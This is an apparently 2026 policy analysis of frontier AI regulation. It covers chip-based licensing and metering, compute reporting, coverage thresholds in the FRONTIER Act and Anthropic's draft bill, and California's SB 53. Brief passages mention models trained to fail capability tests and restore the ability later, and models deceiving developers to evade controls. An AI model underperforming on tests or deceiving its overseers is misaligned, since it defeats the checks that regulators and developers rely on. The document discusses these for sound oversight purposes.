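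The licence issuer has to guard its secret keys for as long as the chips are in use. A thief who obtained the keys could issue unlimited licences, and if the issuer lost every copy, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie recommends backups in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and a requirement that several parties act together to use a key. These precautions need secure buildings and trained staff in more than one place, but Petrie does not estimate their cost.

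The issuer would also have to sign a large number of licences. In one calculation, Petrie assumes that each block receives two a day. At that rate, a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 20 billion licences a day, or about 230,000 a second. Computers can sign licences quickly, so the greater expense is running a service that almost never fails. Licences that last several days would give the issuer time to repair a fault before its customers' chips stopped working.

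Chipmakers would have to keep testing the mechanism, fixing its firmware and responding to customers whose chips had stopped working. CNAS suggests public prizes for finding weaknesses. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* concludes that secure mechanisms will inevitably raise costs. It says the percentage increase may be small because leading AI chips are already so expensive, but gives no dollar figure.

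Finally, a new design standard doesn't change the chips that companies already own. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that a large share of the world's computing power will remain outside any hardware scheme during a long transition. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and nobody retired old chips, the existing chips, which lack the mechanism, would provide half the total after one year and 6% after four. But all of them would still be in use, and 100,000 old H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about a month.

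Some of these chips could meet the requirements through a firmware update. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a licence that could work within a year on existing chips with certain fairly common security features. Location checks are cheap because they can also be added through firmware. But firmware relies on security the chipmaker designed for other purposes, and Petrie warns that a determined owner might therefore defeat it.

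### How ready are the mechanisms?

Ansari bases the four ratings for his 20 mechanisms on technology readiness levels, which run from 1 for a basic idea to 9 for a proven system.

| Rating | Readiness level | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9: prototypes or products work | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, data centre inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | 4–6: needs engineering but no basic research | Customer identification, location verification by software, chip registries |
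| Requires R&D | 2–3: plausible, but no working prototype | On-chip metering, proof of training, hardware off-switches, licences enforced by the chip |
| Speculative | 1: no clear way to build it | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval, networking limits built into chips |

Ansari also judges how well each mechanism would suit a national law, an agreement between two states, a treaty with its own inspectors, and voluntary action by companies. Metering, proof of training and off-switches would all suit a treaty well, because rival states won't trust each other's claims. All three still need research, so he concludes that the mechanisms treaties need most are also the least mature.

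Data centre inspections and power monitoring are exceptions. They also suit a treaty, and governments could use them today. But an inspector can't tell what a chip computed last month by looking at it, and power use alone doesn't show whether a data centre is training AI or running a climate simulation.

A national government needs the advanced mechanisms much less. Ansari's best options for national law include billing records and customer identification, which need no new chips. He advises governments to pay for research into the immature mechanisms instead of passing laws that depend on them working.

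He also thinks time is short, because governments can require these mechanisms only while a few companies in allied countries make the most advanced chips. He estimates that this advantage could fade between about 2032 and 2036. If development had started in April 2026, when he was writing, the mechanisms would have become widespread between late 2031 and 2034, allowing four years for the new chips to spread.

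The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, not a survey of experts, and chipmakers may have made progress they haven't disclosed. Ansari also says he didn't study economic costs, so a high rating doesn't mean a mechanism is cheap.

### Flaws and old rules that stay in use

A flawed circuit is harder to correct than a badly worded form, which a government can fix before the next quarter's reports. Petrie would permanently wire the public key that checks licences into each block, so that nobody could replace it. If someone later broke the signature method, perhaps with a quantum computer, the chipmaker couldn't change it without replacing the chips. Petrie proposes putting several kinds of block in each chip, so that one broken method doesn't defeat them all, but the chipmaker would then have more designs to test.

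A rule can also become obsolete while the chips that enforce it are still running. The Commerce Department once asked for comments on limiting communication between AI chips to less than one gigabyte per second outside an approved group. The limit was meant to stop anyone from combining small groups of chips into a cluster large enough for frontier training. But developers are learning to train models with much less communication, and start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, according to Ansari.

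Those models are far smaller than frontier ones, so the limit might still hinder a leading developer. But it would become less useful every year, while scientists who needed fast connections for other work would suffer from it for the whole life of their chips.

Chipmakers could avoid this by building a general-purpose meter and putting the rule in the licence, which the issuer can change. The mechanism would then stay useful for longer, but the issuer would gain more power over chips that customers had already bought, and foreign buyers would have more reason to worry.

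### Why foreign buyers might not trust the chips

A buyer in Brazil can read the published design of a chip's security module but can't easily check that the chip matches it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single technique gives enough protection against tampering during design and manufacture. Petrie suggests taking apart a sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits. That would reassure a government with a good laboratory more than it would a small cloud company.

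Even an honestly run licence gives someone else the power to stop the buyer's machines. Sharing that power among several governments might help, since no single one could then cut off a customer. But Ansari found no detailed design for such a system, and its designers would have to decide what happens when one government doesn't respond. A meter is less threatening because it reports on a chip but can't stop it.

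The mechanisms could also increase sales. CNAS suggests that the Commerce Department promise not to extend export controls to new countries if chipmakers add certain security functions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* argues similarly but notes that governments might need to be extremely confident in the mechanisms before relaxing existing controls. None of these works estimates how many sales chipmakers would gain or lose. The effect probably depends on the mechanism. A customer in a country facing new export controls might accept a meter in exchange for access but reject a chip that the US government could switch off.

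### Could hardware replace intrusive inspections?

Supporters make a good case that building monitoring into chips could protect trade secrets. With a secure meter, a developer could give a regulator a signed total instead of opening its records, code or model to an auditor. The chip could also run an auditor's test in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that keeps its contents hidden. The auditor would learn the model's score without seeing its weights, and the developer couldn't train the model to pass because it wouldn't see the questions.

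Current chips can't do this for a large model. According to Ansari, sealed environments on AI chips don't yet work across many chips at once, although Nvidia has indicated that a later generation will support this. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that even versions with weaker security could help a government regulate domestic companies while protecting their privacy. That is plausible, because a company with a reputation and an American headquarters has more to lose from tampering than a smuggler does.

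Hardware would take a long time to pay for itself through savings on audits alone. If five frontier developers each spent $2 million a year on audits, as in the earlier example, and hardware made those audits unnecessary, they would save $10 million a year. At that rate, recovering the $75 million from the cheaper design example would take seven and a half years, and recovering the $400 million would take 40 years. In practice the audits would continue, because chips can't be used to determine whether a company's safety staff have enough authority.

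The stronger reasons to pay for hardware are that it can protect secrets and check on parties that won't admit inspectors. A developer that feared losing $1 billion in a leak might pay for a meter that kept its records private. Two rival states might accept signed totals from each other's data centres even if neither would let the other's engineers inside. Chipmakers may build part of the technology anyway, because encryption between chips helps developers protect their models from theft.

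### Chip requirements and compute reporting compared

| | Compute reporting | Requirement built into chips |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $67,000 per company a year, using the official hours at $200 an hour | No published total; includes design, any loss of speed, key security and years of support |
| Time to deploy | The first reports could arrive within months of a final rule | Perhaps a year for firmware on some existing chips; about 5.5 to eight years for new hardware to become widespread |
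| Reversibility | Repealing the rule ends the reports | The government can stop using the mechanism, but the circuits stay in the chips |
| What it reveals | Training plans, security measures and test results, under the 2024 proposal | As little as a signed total, if the designers limit it to that |
| Resistance to false reports | Low, unless officials compare reports with other records | High for chips that have the mechanism and that nobody has tampered with; none for other chips |

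Compute reporting is clearly better in the first three rows. A chip requirement can protect privacy better, depending on its design, but a meter that also recorded which data a developer used could reveal more than a form does.

The main reason to pay for monitoring hardware is that it resists false reports, so its value depends on how likely companies are to lie and how else officials could catch them. If an American developer rents its chips, officials could cheaply find most large omissions by checking its cloud bills, and hundreds of its employees would know about the unreported run. A foreign government that owns its data centres has no independent cloud provider whose bills could be checked, and its employees may not be free to speak, so other countries would learn much more from a secure meter.

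## Where should the strict rules begin?

Strict rules should probably begin with companies that train very large models and spend around $1 billion a year on AI research. They should also cover a smaller developer if tests show its model is dangerous. Reporting costs so little that it can begin much lower, perhaps at 10^25 operations. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, comes fairly close to this, but it would let a well-funded company avoid audits until it started earning money.

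### Comparing harm with cost

A duty is worth imposing on a group of companies if

p × H × r > c

where p is the chance that a company in the group causes a catastrophe in a given year, H is the damage it would do, r is the share of that damage the duty would prevent on average, and c is what the duty costs the company each year. The cost includes delay and the value of any product or research the company gives up.

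Only c has even a rough estimate. Nobody knows p, because no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that recent incident reports from leading laboratories include no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths. The value of r is almost as uncertain. H has a legal minimum but no maximum. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill define a catastrophe as more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

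Rearranging the comparison shows how likely a catastrophe must be before a duty is worth its cost. The table uses the costs from the earlier examples, a $1 billion catastrophe, and invented values for r.

| Duty | Cost per company per year | Share of damage prevented | Yearly chance of catastrophe at which the duty breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute reporting | $67,000 | 1% | 1 in 150 |
| Audit | $2 million | 10% | 1 in 50 |
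| Audit and a 30-day wait before release | $12.3 million | 20% | 1 in 16 |

An audit would break even for a company with a 1 in 50 chance each year of doing $1 billion of damage. An ordinary software start-up doesn't pose that much risk, so it shouldn't have to pay for one. For a catastrophe of $100 billion, the audit would break even at a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000, which is easier to believe of a frontier developer.

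The same rule can also burden a small group more than a large one. A $2 million audit would end a university project with a $3 million budget, and society would lose whatever the project might have discovered. A leading developer's model is likely to be more capable, have more users and attract more skilled thieves than a university's. These differences in cost and risk are reasons to limit the expensive duties to a few companies.

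Duties that cost little to meet should cover more companies than the strict rules do, partly because a regulator can't estimate p for companies it knows nothing about. A short report on each large model would help the regulator decide which developers need closer attention.

### Compute as a first filter

A test for dangerous abilities would identify the models that need strict rules more accurately than training compute does, but full tests are expensive. A compute threshold can reduce the number of models that need testing.

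Suppose developers train 1,000 models a year, ten of them are dangerous, and a full set of tests costs $1 million per model (all invented figures). Testing every model would cost $1 billion. If 30 models use more than 10^26 operations in training, and nine of the dangerous ones are among them, testing only those 30 would cost $30 million. Fully testing the other 970 to find the tenth dangerous model would cost another $970 million. Giving each of the 970 a quick $10,000 test would cost $9.7 million and might find the tenth model.

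The filter works badly if many dangerous models use less compute than the threshold, as efficient or specialised ones may. A developer can also get a capable model from a modest main training run by adding heavy post-training, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts this later training towards the threshold, so a model with 7 × 10^25 operations in its main run and 4 × 10^25 in later training would be a frontier model. The bill doesn't count the extra computation a model uses when it spends longer on an answer, which can also improve its results. It also doesn't mention the training of a "teacher" model, so a developer could probably still use distillation to stay below the threshold.

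The same counting rule may cover some companies by mistake. Read literally, it would cover a start-up that downloaded an open-source model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and spent $1,000 adjusting it. SB 1047 avoided this by covering fine-tuned models only above 3 × 10^25 operations of additional training. The burden under the FRONTIER Act would be fairly light, because a company that size would only have to publish a report on the model and report serious incidents, but Congress could still fix the mistake by adding one sentence.

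### Revenue and research spending

Revenue is easy to check because companies already keep accounts. It is a good measure of what a company can afford and a rough measure of how many people use its products. But it is a poor measure of danger, particularly before a model goes on sale, because a developer that has no product yet or gives its models away can have a dangerous model and no revenue.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, shows how a revenue test can leave out new systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) explains that the bill would cover a system only if it cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices and the company offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A completely new system would have no revenue from the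 previous year, so the bill might not cover it until long after its release, unless regulators treated it as a new version of an old one.

The bill also leaves out systems that a developer hasn't offered to anyone else. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but that incident involved an unreleased model and began during a test, so the bill probably wouldn't have applied to it.

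Companies could argue about which revenue counts. Anthropic's proposed test uses revenue from AI, so a search company that adds AI answers to its results would have to decide how much of its advertising income comes from AI. The FRONTIER Act uses a simpler test, total revenue, and applies it only to companies that have trained a frontier model. Without that limit, the test would cover every large retailer.

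Research spending is a better trigger for expensive duties. A company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford an audit, and it will reach that level before it has many customers. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued that tying coverage to research investment would spare smaller innovators, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

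A spending test can still cover the wrong company, such as a carmaker that spends $1 billion on self-driving software and trains one large general-purpose model as an experiment. It misses a laboratory that achieves a lot with little money. It could also miss a developer that gets computing power free from a government or at a discount from an investor, because the FRONTIER Act counts only amounts the company has "paid or incurred".

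Developers can also reclassify their spending. The same chips can train new models and serve customers, so a company near the limit has a reason to attribute more of their cost to serving customers. The FRONTIER Act prevents one form of reclassification by counting the money whether the company records it as an expense or an investment. However, it also counts money spent on security and safety evaluation, so a company just below the limit could cross it by hiring more safety testers. Casper and colleagues recommended leaving safety work out of compute totals to avoid this problem, and Congress could leave it out of spending totals too.

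### Tested capability

A capability threshold applies strict duties to any model that performs well enough on a dangerous task, such as planning a cyberattack, regardless of who built it or how little it cost. It is therefore the best trigger for covering efficient models.

A rule based on test scores can cover harmless models. A model might score well on a biology test by repeating textbook material, which adds almost nothing to the danger. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could easily find without an AI model. A good test would likewise compare what people can do with the model and without it.

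Tests can also miss a dangerous model. A developer could train its model to get the questions wrong and restore the ability later. Random checks after release and questions chosen by outsiders would each make this riskier for the developer.

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for governments, Anthropic (2026) suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, because dangerous models may need less compute to train, but it doesn't propose a score. The American AI Security Act, introduced by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler in November, would instead make tests a condition of release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers of covered models would have to give the National Security Agency access for 30 days, or 60 with an extension, and generally follow the agency's recommendations before release. The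 bill still needs some other way to decide which models to send to the agency.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Some duties only make sense for a whole company. A developer has one security team and one set of rules for using its unreleased models, so an auditor doesn't need to examine them again for every model. Regulating the company also means that a developer already covered because of one training run gains nothing by stopping another just below the threshold.

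This approach suits dangers that arise before release. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act in November to add disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. A developer could do this for months without selling anything, so a rule that starts on the release date would not cover that work.

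If company-based regulation is applied too broadly, a large company would have to file safety plans even for its spelling checker. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by applying its duties only to the company's frontier models. Company-based regulation could also miss a small company with one very dangerous model, and this is harder to avoid without some test of the model itself.

A company can also split itself up. The FRONTIER Act combines a developer's revenue and spending with those of its affiliates, but its definition of an affiliate refers only to control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. A court might well conclude that Congress meant to include directly owned subsidiaries too, but saying so in the bill would be safer.

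### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. They developed it from the draft federal bill they had published in June. The bill uses training compute to determine which developers it covers, and company size to determine how much each must do.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by its release date; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
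| Large frontier developer | Also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire an independent auditor every year; register and pay a fee; report every three months on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the past three years | Hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its safeguards suffice, with a report at least every six months |

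The limits are lower than they look because they apply to combined spending over three years. Spending about $333 million a year adds up to $1 billion in that time.

The verification organisation would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This is similar to the comparison at the start of the section, but it covers the whole model instead of the next safeguard. Suppose a model is expected to bring $10 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the model passes easily. A $10 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $500 million in expected damage, but the developer wouldn't need it to pass. A better standard would be whether any further safeguard was worth its cost.

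The verification organisation could recommend such a safeguard anyway, and the developer would have 14 days to explain what it planned to do. The bill itself doesn't require the developer to follow the recommendations, but it lets the Commerce Department write rules about when corrective action is mandatory.

In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model, including one from a developer in the lowest tier. The steps are:

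1. The Secretary decides provisionally that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
2. The provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and it expires after 45 days at the latest.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request and has to show that the evidence supports the order.
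4. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it, but only with a new written finding each time.

Anyone who ignored an order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and ten years in prison if they did so wilfully. No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. In the earlier example, where a new model brought in an extra $342,000 a day, a mistaken 45-day order would cost the developer $15.4 million before a judge heard the case. Suspending a leading developer's main product would cost far more.

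These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might have prevented the government from using export controls to suddenly suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. But a future administration could argue that it was using export controls for some other reason.

The bill probably won't pass in this form. Saxena (2026) reported in September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. By late November Trahan had released only a summary of her new version, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes. If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January, its sponsors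 will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's framework would cover a developer that trained models using more than 10^25 operations and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The law firm Baker Botts describes Anthropic's draft bill as a legal version of the framework. But the draft is private, and the firm takes these figures from the framework, so the bill's thresholds could differ.

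Anthropic's rules apply to companies that meet either a revenue or a spending threshold, so a company with no revenue is covered once it spends enough. The two higher tiers of the FRONTIER Act require both revenue and spending.

Anthropic has also raised its proposed revenue limit to $500 million. Its earlier proposal, described in PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, suggested limits of about $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending. The higher revenue limit exempts some smaller competitors but not Anthropic, which counts against the suspicion that the company wants rules to burden its rivals.

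Anthropic's draft is more cautious than the FRONTIER Act about stopping a model. The Secretary of Commerce could act alone under the Act but would need a judge's order under the draft. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that officials couldn't suspend a model themselves even if they concluded that the danger was imminent. No other federal agency could halt it either.

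A judge can act quickly in an emergency, so the main drawback of this safeguard may be the time the department needs to prepare its case. As a compromise, the department could stop a model at once, but the order would expire after a few days unless a judge approved it. Anthropic's framework lists something similar as an option. This would protect the public during those days and spare the developer a 45-day wait to see a judge.

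Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government couldn't block a model that was likely to kill a few people or do less than $1 billion of damage. It also points out that fraud isn't among the dangers that would justify a halt. The article goes too far when it concludes that the government couldn't regulate such a model, because the draft bill's requirements to test models and report incidents don't depend on that threshold.

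The FRONTIER Act has the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but it also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as thefts and frauds that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

On cost alone, a $1 billion limit looks too high. If a model might do $500 million of damage and a $15.4 million halt would prevent it, the halt would be worth it whenever the chance of that damage was above about 3%. The better argument for a high limit is that officials may misuse the power to stop a product. Anthropic recently experienced a suspension that it considered unjustified, and it also has an interest in making future suspensions harder.

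### Four invented developers

In this example, a giant company, a well-funded newcomer, a university and an efficient small laboratory have each trained a general-purpose model. The laboratory used an unusually good training method, and its model is as capable as the giant company's previous one. Every model except the university's passes a test for dangerous knowledge of biology.

| | Giant | Newcomer | University | Efficient laboratory |
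|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Total revenue per year | $20 billion | None | $2 billion, none from AI | $40 million |
| AI research spending per year | $15 billion | $1.2 billion, in its first year | $3 million | $150 million |
| Above 10^25 operations? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Above 10^26 operations? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Total revenue above $500 million? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
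| AI research spending above $1 billion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Dangerous in tests? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Highest tier | Lowest tier | Not covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic's framework | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Every test covers the giant. The total revenue test gives the worst results because it covers the university, which has a harmless model but collects a lot in tuition, and misses both the newcomer and the laboratory.

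The FRONTIER Act treats the newcomer too lightly. Before its first release, the newcomer would have no report to publish, and its only regular duty would be to report serious incidents. It wouldn't need a safety plan, an auditor or quarterly reports on internal use. If it then sold $5 million of subscriptions a month, it would pass the $50 million threshold in the eleventh month and have another 90 days to comply. It could therefore operate without these safeguards for about 14 months after its first sale, in addition to the time it spent training and using models internally.

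A $2 million audit would cost the newcomer only 0.17% of its research spending. Congress could close the gap by removing the revenue condition from the middle tier, since a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford an auditor. Anthropic's framework handles this case correctly.

The efficient laboratory is harder to cover. Of the tests in the table, only the capability test and the threshold of 10^25 operations identify it. It is too small for Anthropic's rules and used too little compute for the FRONTIER Act. The Secretary's emergency power wouldn't apply to it either, because its model isn't legally a frontier model.

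Requiring the laboratory to notify the government and take a short standard test at 10^25 operations would help, and the test might cost only about $100,000. Further duties would follow only if the result was worrying, and they should address the danger the testers found, such as by protecting the model's weights and blocking requests about weapons. The full set of corporate duties would be excessive, since the $2 million audit alone would cost 5% of the laboratory's revenue.

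None of the AI-specific tests covers the university, and none should. That might change if it had trained a model of the same size mainly on biological data. The Commerce Department had planned to survey such models if their training used more than 10^23 operations, and a short test would be reasonable for them too.

### How thresholds age

A fixed compute threshold becomes both too strict and too lax. If computing gets 30% cheaper each year, a run of 10^26 operations that cost $100 million in 2025 would cost about $17 million in 2030 and $3 million in 2035. By then, the threshold would cover many ordinary companies.

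Now suppose that better algorithms also halve the compute needed for a given ability each year. After three years, a developer could match a 10^26 model with 1.25 × 10^25 operations, and the threshold would miss it. (Both rates are invented, but both trends are real.)

Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on where the danger comes from. If a model is dangerous once it can help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall, because models with that ability are getting cheaper to train. If the danger comes mainly from models that are far ahead of everyone's defences, the threshold should rise as the most advanced models improve. An older model may be less of a threat in cyberattacks once defenders have better models, but one that can help someone make a virus would still be dangerous, because better software doesn't give people immunity.

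The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the official's rulemaking power as "narrow". These limits reassure small companies that an agency won't suddenly include them. Yet the bill also requires the official to consider better algorithms, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold.

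Two years is also a long time between reviews. In 2024, Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that the compute used to train leading models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow about 17-fold between reviews. Anthropic's framework calls for a review at least once a year, with advice from industry, universities and civil society.

Congress shouldn't have to update the thresholds itself, because it is too slow. In July, committees approved the 11 bills that Obernolte and Trahan had made from the rest of their June draft, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. An agency can act faster, but companies will lobby it, and a threshold that may change at any time makes investment harder to plan.

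A reasonable arrangement would let the agency raise or lower thresholds but make lowering them harder. Before lowering one, the agency might have to publish test results showing that smaller models had become dangerous, and then wait 180 days, the notice the FRONTIER Act already requires for increases. The agency could have this power only over reporting and short tests, leaving Congress to decide whether smaller companies need audits.

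Another option is to set the threshold automatically, for example at a tenth of the largest known training run. Nobody would have to vote to update it, but it would rise even if older abilities remained dangerous. It would also depend on the leading developers reporting their compute accurately. Money thresholds are easier to maintain. Anthropic would adjust its revenue limit for inflation, which is enough to keep it from gradually covering smaller companies.

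### How tiers reduce the jump in cost

A single AI threshold could hold developers back, much as the 50-employee threshold did in France. Suppose reporting, a $2 million audit and a $10 million continuous assessment programme all began with a company's first run of 10^26 operations. Together they would cost about 12% of a $100 million run, and a company planning such a run might well make it slightly smaller.

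With tiers like those in the FRONTIER Act, each cost starts when the company is large enough to bear it.

| Boundary | New cost per year | Share of average yearly AI spending at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| First run above 10^26 operations | $67,000 | 0.07%, taking the $100 million run as the year's spending |
| $1 billion of AI spending over three years | $2 million | 0.6% |
| $10 billion of AI spending over three years | $10 million | 0.3% |

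The $67,000 comes from the 2024 reporting proposal and the $10 million is invented, so the exact percentages don't matter much. Even if the real costs were five times higher, no step would take more than 3% of spending, and few companies would give up a better model to save that.

Each tier adds expense, since its boundary needs a definition, someone to check it and lawyers to handle disputes. Three tiers are probably enough for perhaps a few dozen companies. Within a tier, the auditor could do more work at larger companies, as financial auditors do, so that the cost would rise gradually without another legal boundary. The 90 days that the FRONTIER Act gives a company after it crosses a boundary should be enough to hire an auditor, if one is available.

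## Which design choices reduce opposition, and what do they give up?

Regulators can address real complaints from companies while giving up little by keeping reports confidential and accepting another government's version of the same form. They give up much more if they drop audits or ignore an incident until it injures someone. California made all four concessions in SB 53, the AI safety law that Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The concessions probably helped the law pass, but some opponents of state AI rules don't seem willing to accept even light ones.

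### What California dropped, kept and added

SB 53 mainly requires developers to explain what they are doing, while SB 1047 would have restricted their actions. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), SB 53 applies to any company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties apply only if the company also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

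| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Publish a redacted version and follow it | Kept, for large developers only |
| Protecting models from theft | Required | Large developers describe their own practices in the safety plan |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Dropped |
| Ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model | Yes | Dropped |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Dropped |
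| Cloud customer identification | Yes | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Risks from models used only inside the company | No regular report | Added: a confidential summary, normally every three months |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Kept, for employees who work on safety risks |
| Public computing cluster | Yes | Kept |
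| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% | $1 million |

A frontier developer below the revenue limit still has to publish a report on each new model, but the report only has to cover basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model handles and its intended uses. A company with $400 million in revenue, for example, doesn't have to say whether its model could help someone make a weapon.

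The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, lists 13 changes that legislators made to meet objections. They dropped a requirement for audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and barred cities and counties from writing their own rules for frontier models.

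Legislators narrowed some categories of "critical safety incident" to events that cause actual harm, which may be the most damaging change. Developers have to report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if it results in death or injury. SB 1047 would also have covered such incidents when they merely increased the risk of a catastrophe.

Read literally, SB 53 probably doesn't cover the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt, but only when the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway, but a less open company could have argued that it had nothing to report.

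### Did the concessions win over opponents?

OpenAI, Google and Meta wrote letters objecting to SB 1047. The committee's analysis of SB 53 lists Anthropic as a supporter and no AI developer as an opponent. Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* describes the companies as divided, with Anthropic an early supporter that would still prefer a federal standard.

The trade associations changed their positions less. Chamber of Progress opposed both bills, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it, and CalChamber had welcomed the veto of SB 1047. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest amendments. A company's absence from the list of opponents doesn't prove support either, because OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 and a company can leave the lobbying to its trade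 association.

The state senate passed the final versions of the two bills by similar margins, voting 30 to 9 for SB 1047 (encyclopedia entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*) and 29 to 8 for SB 53 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Amendments didn't reliably win votes within a session, either. The senate had passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1 before legislators softened it (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024).

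Newsom changed his mind between SB 1047 and SB 53, probably only partly because of the concessions. His main published objection to SB 1047 was that it selected models by size and cost. SB 53 still does this, using training compute and company revenue, and it also leaves out the small specialised models he had worried about.

However, Newsom had a stake in the second bill. After the veto, he asked a group of experts to propose a policy, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that SB 53 adopted key parts of the experts' report. New York's legislature had also passed a similar bill, so California would no longer be acting alone. In his signing statement, Newsom pointed to the lack of a federal framework, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Two months before the vote on SB 53, the US Senate had rejected a ten-year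 freeze on state AI laws, which made Congress less likely to override a California law soon.

The largest developers also had less to lose. They were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, as the law itself notes, so SB 53 mostly made an existing practice compulsory for them.

Dropping the release ban and the annual audit probably made it easier for Newsom to sign the later bill, because those were the most expensive requirements in the bill he had vetoed. The case for removing the audits planned for 2030 is weaker, because Illinois adopted annual audits less than a year later. California may have given up a useful check to avoid opposition that was about to weaken.

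### Cheaper ways to answer objections

Companies worry that reports will expose their secrets. SB 53 lets them black out trade secrets and security details in anything they publish, as long as they describe what they removed, explain why, and keep the original for five years. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the public records law.

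Officials still see the information, so the government loses little, but outside researchers lose more. From 2027 they will get an anonymized annual summary of incidents. With perhaps half a dozen companies reporting, the office can't include much detail without revealing which company it is describing.

Less frequent reporting saves staff time but leaves officials with older information. If new risks appear evenly through the year, officials learn about them an average of six weeks late from quarterly reports, three months late from half-yearly reports and six months late from annual ones. SB 53 lets a large developer replace the three-month schedule for reporting internal risks with another "reasonable" schedule it chooses. A company with bad news could choose a long interval, and the state would then have to argue over whether it was reasonable.

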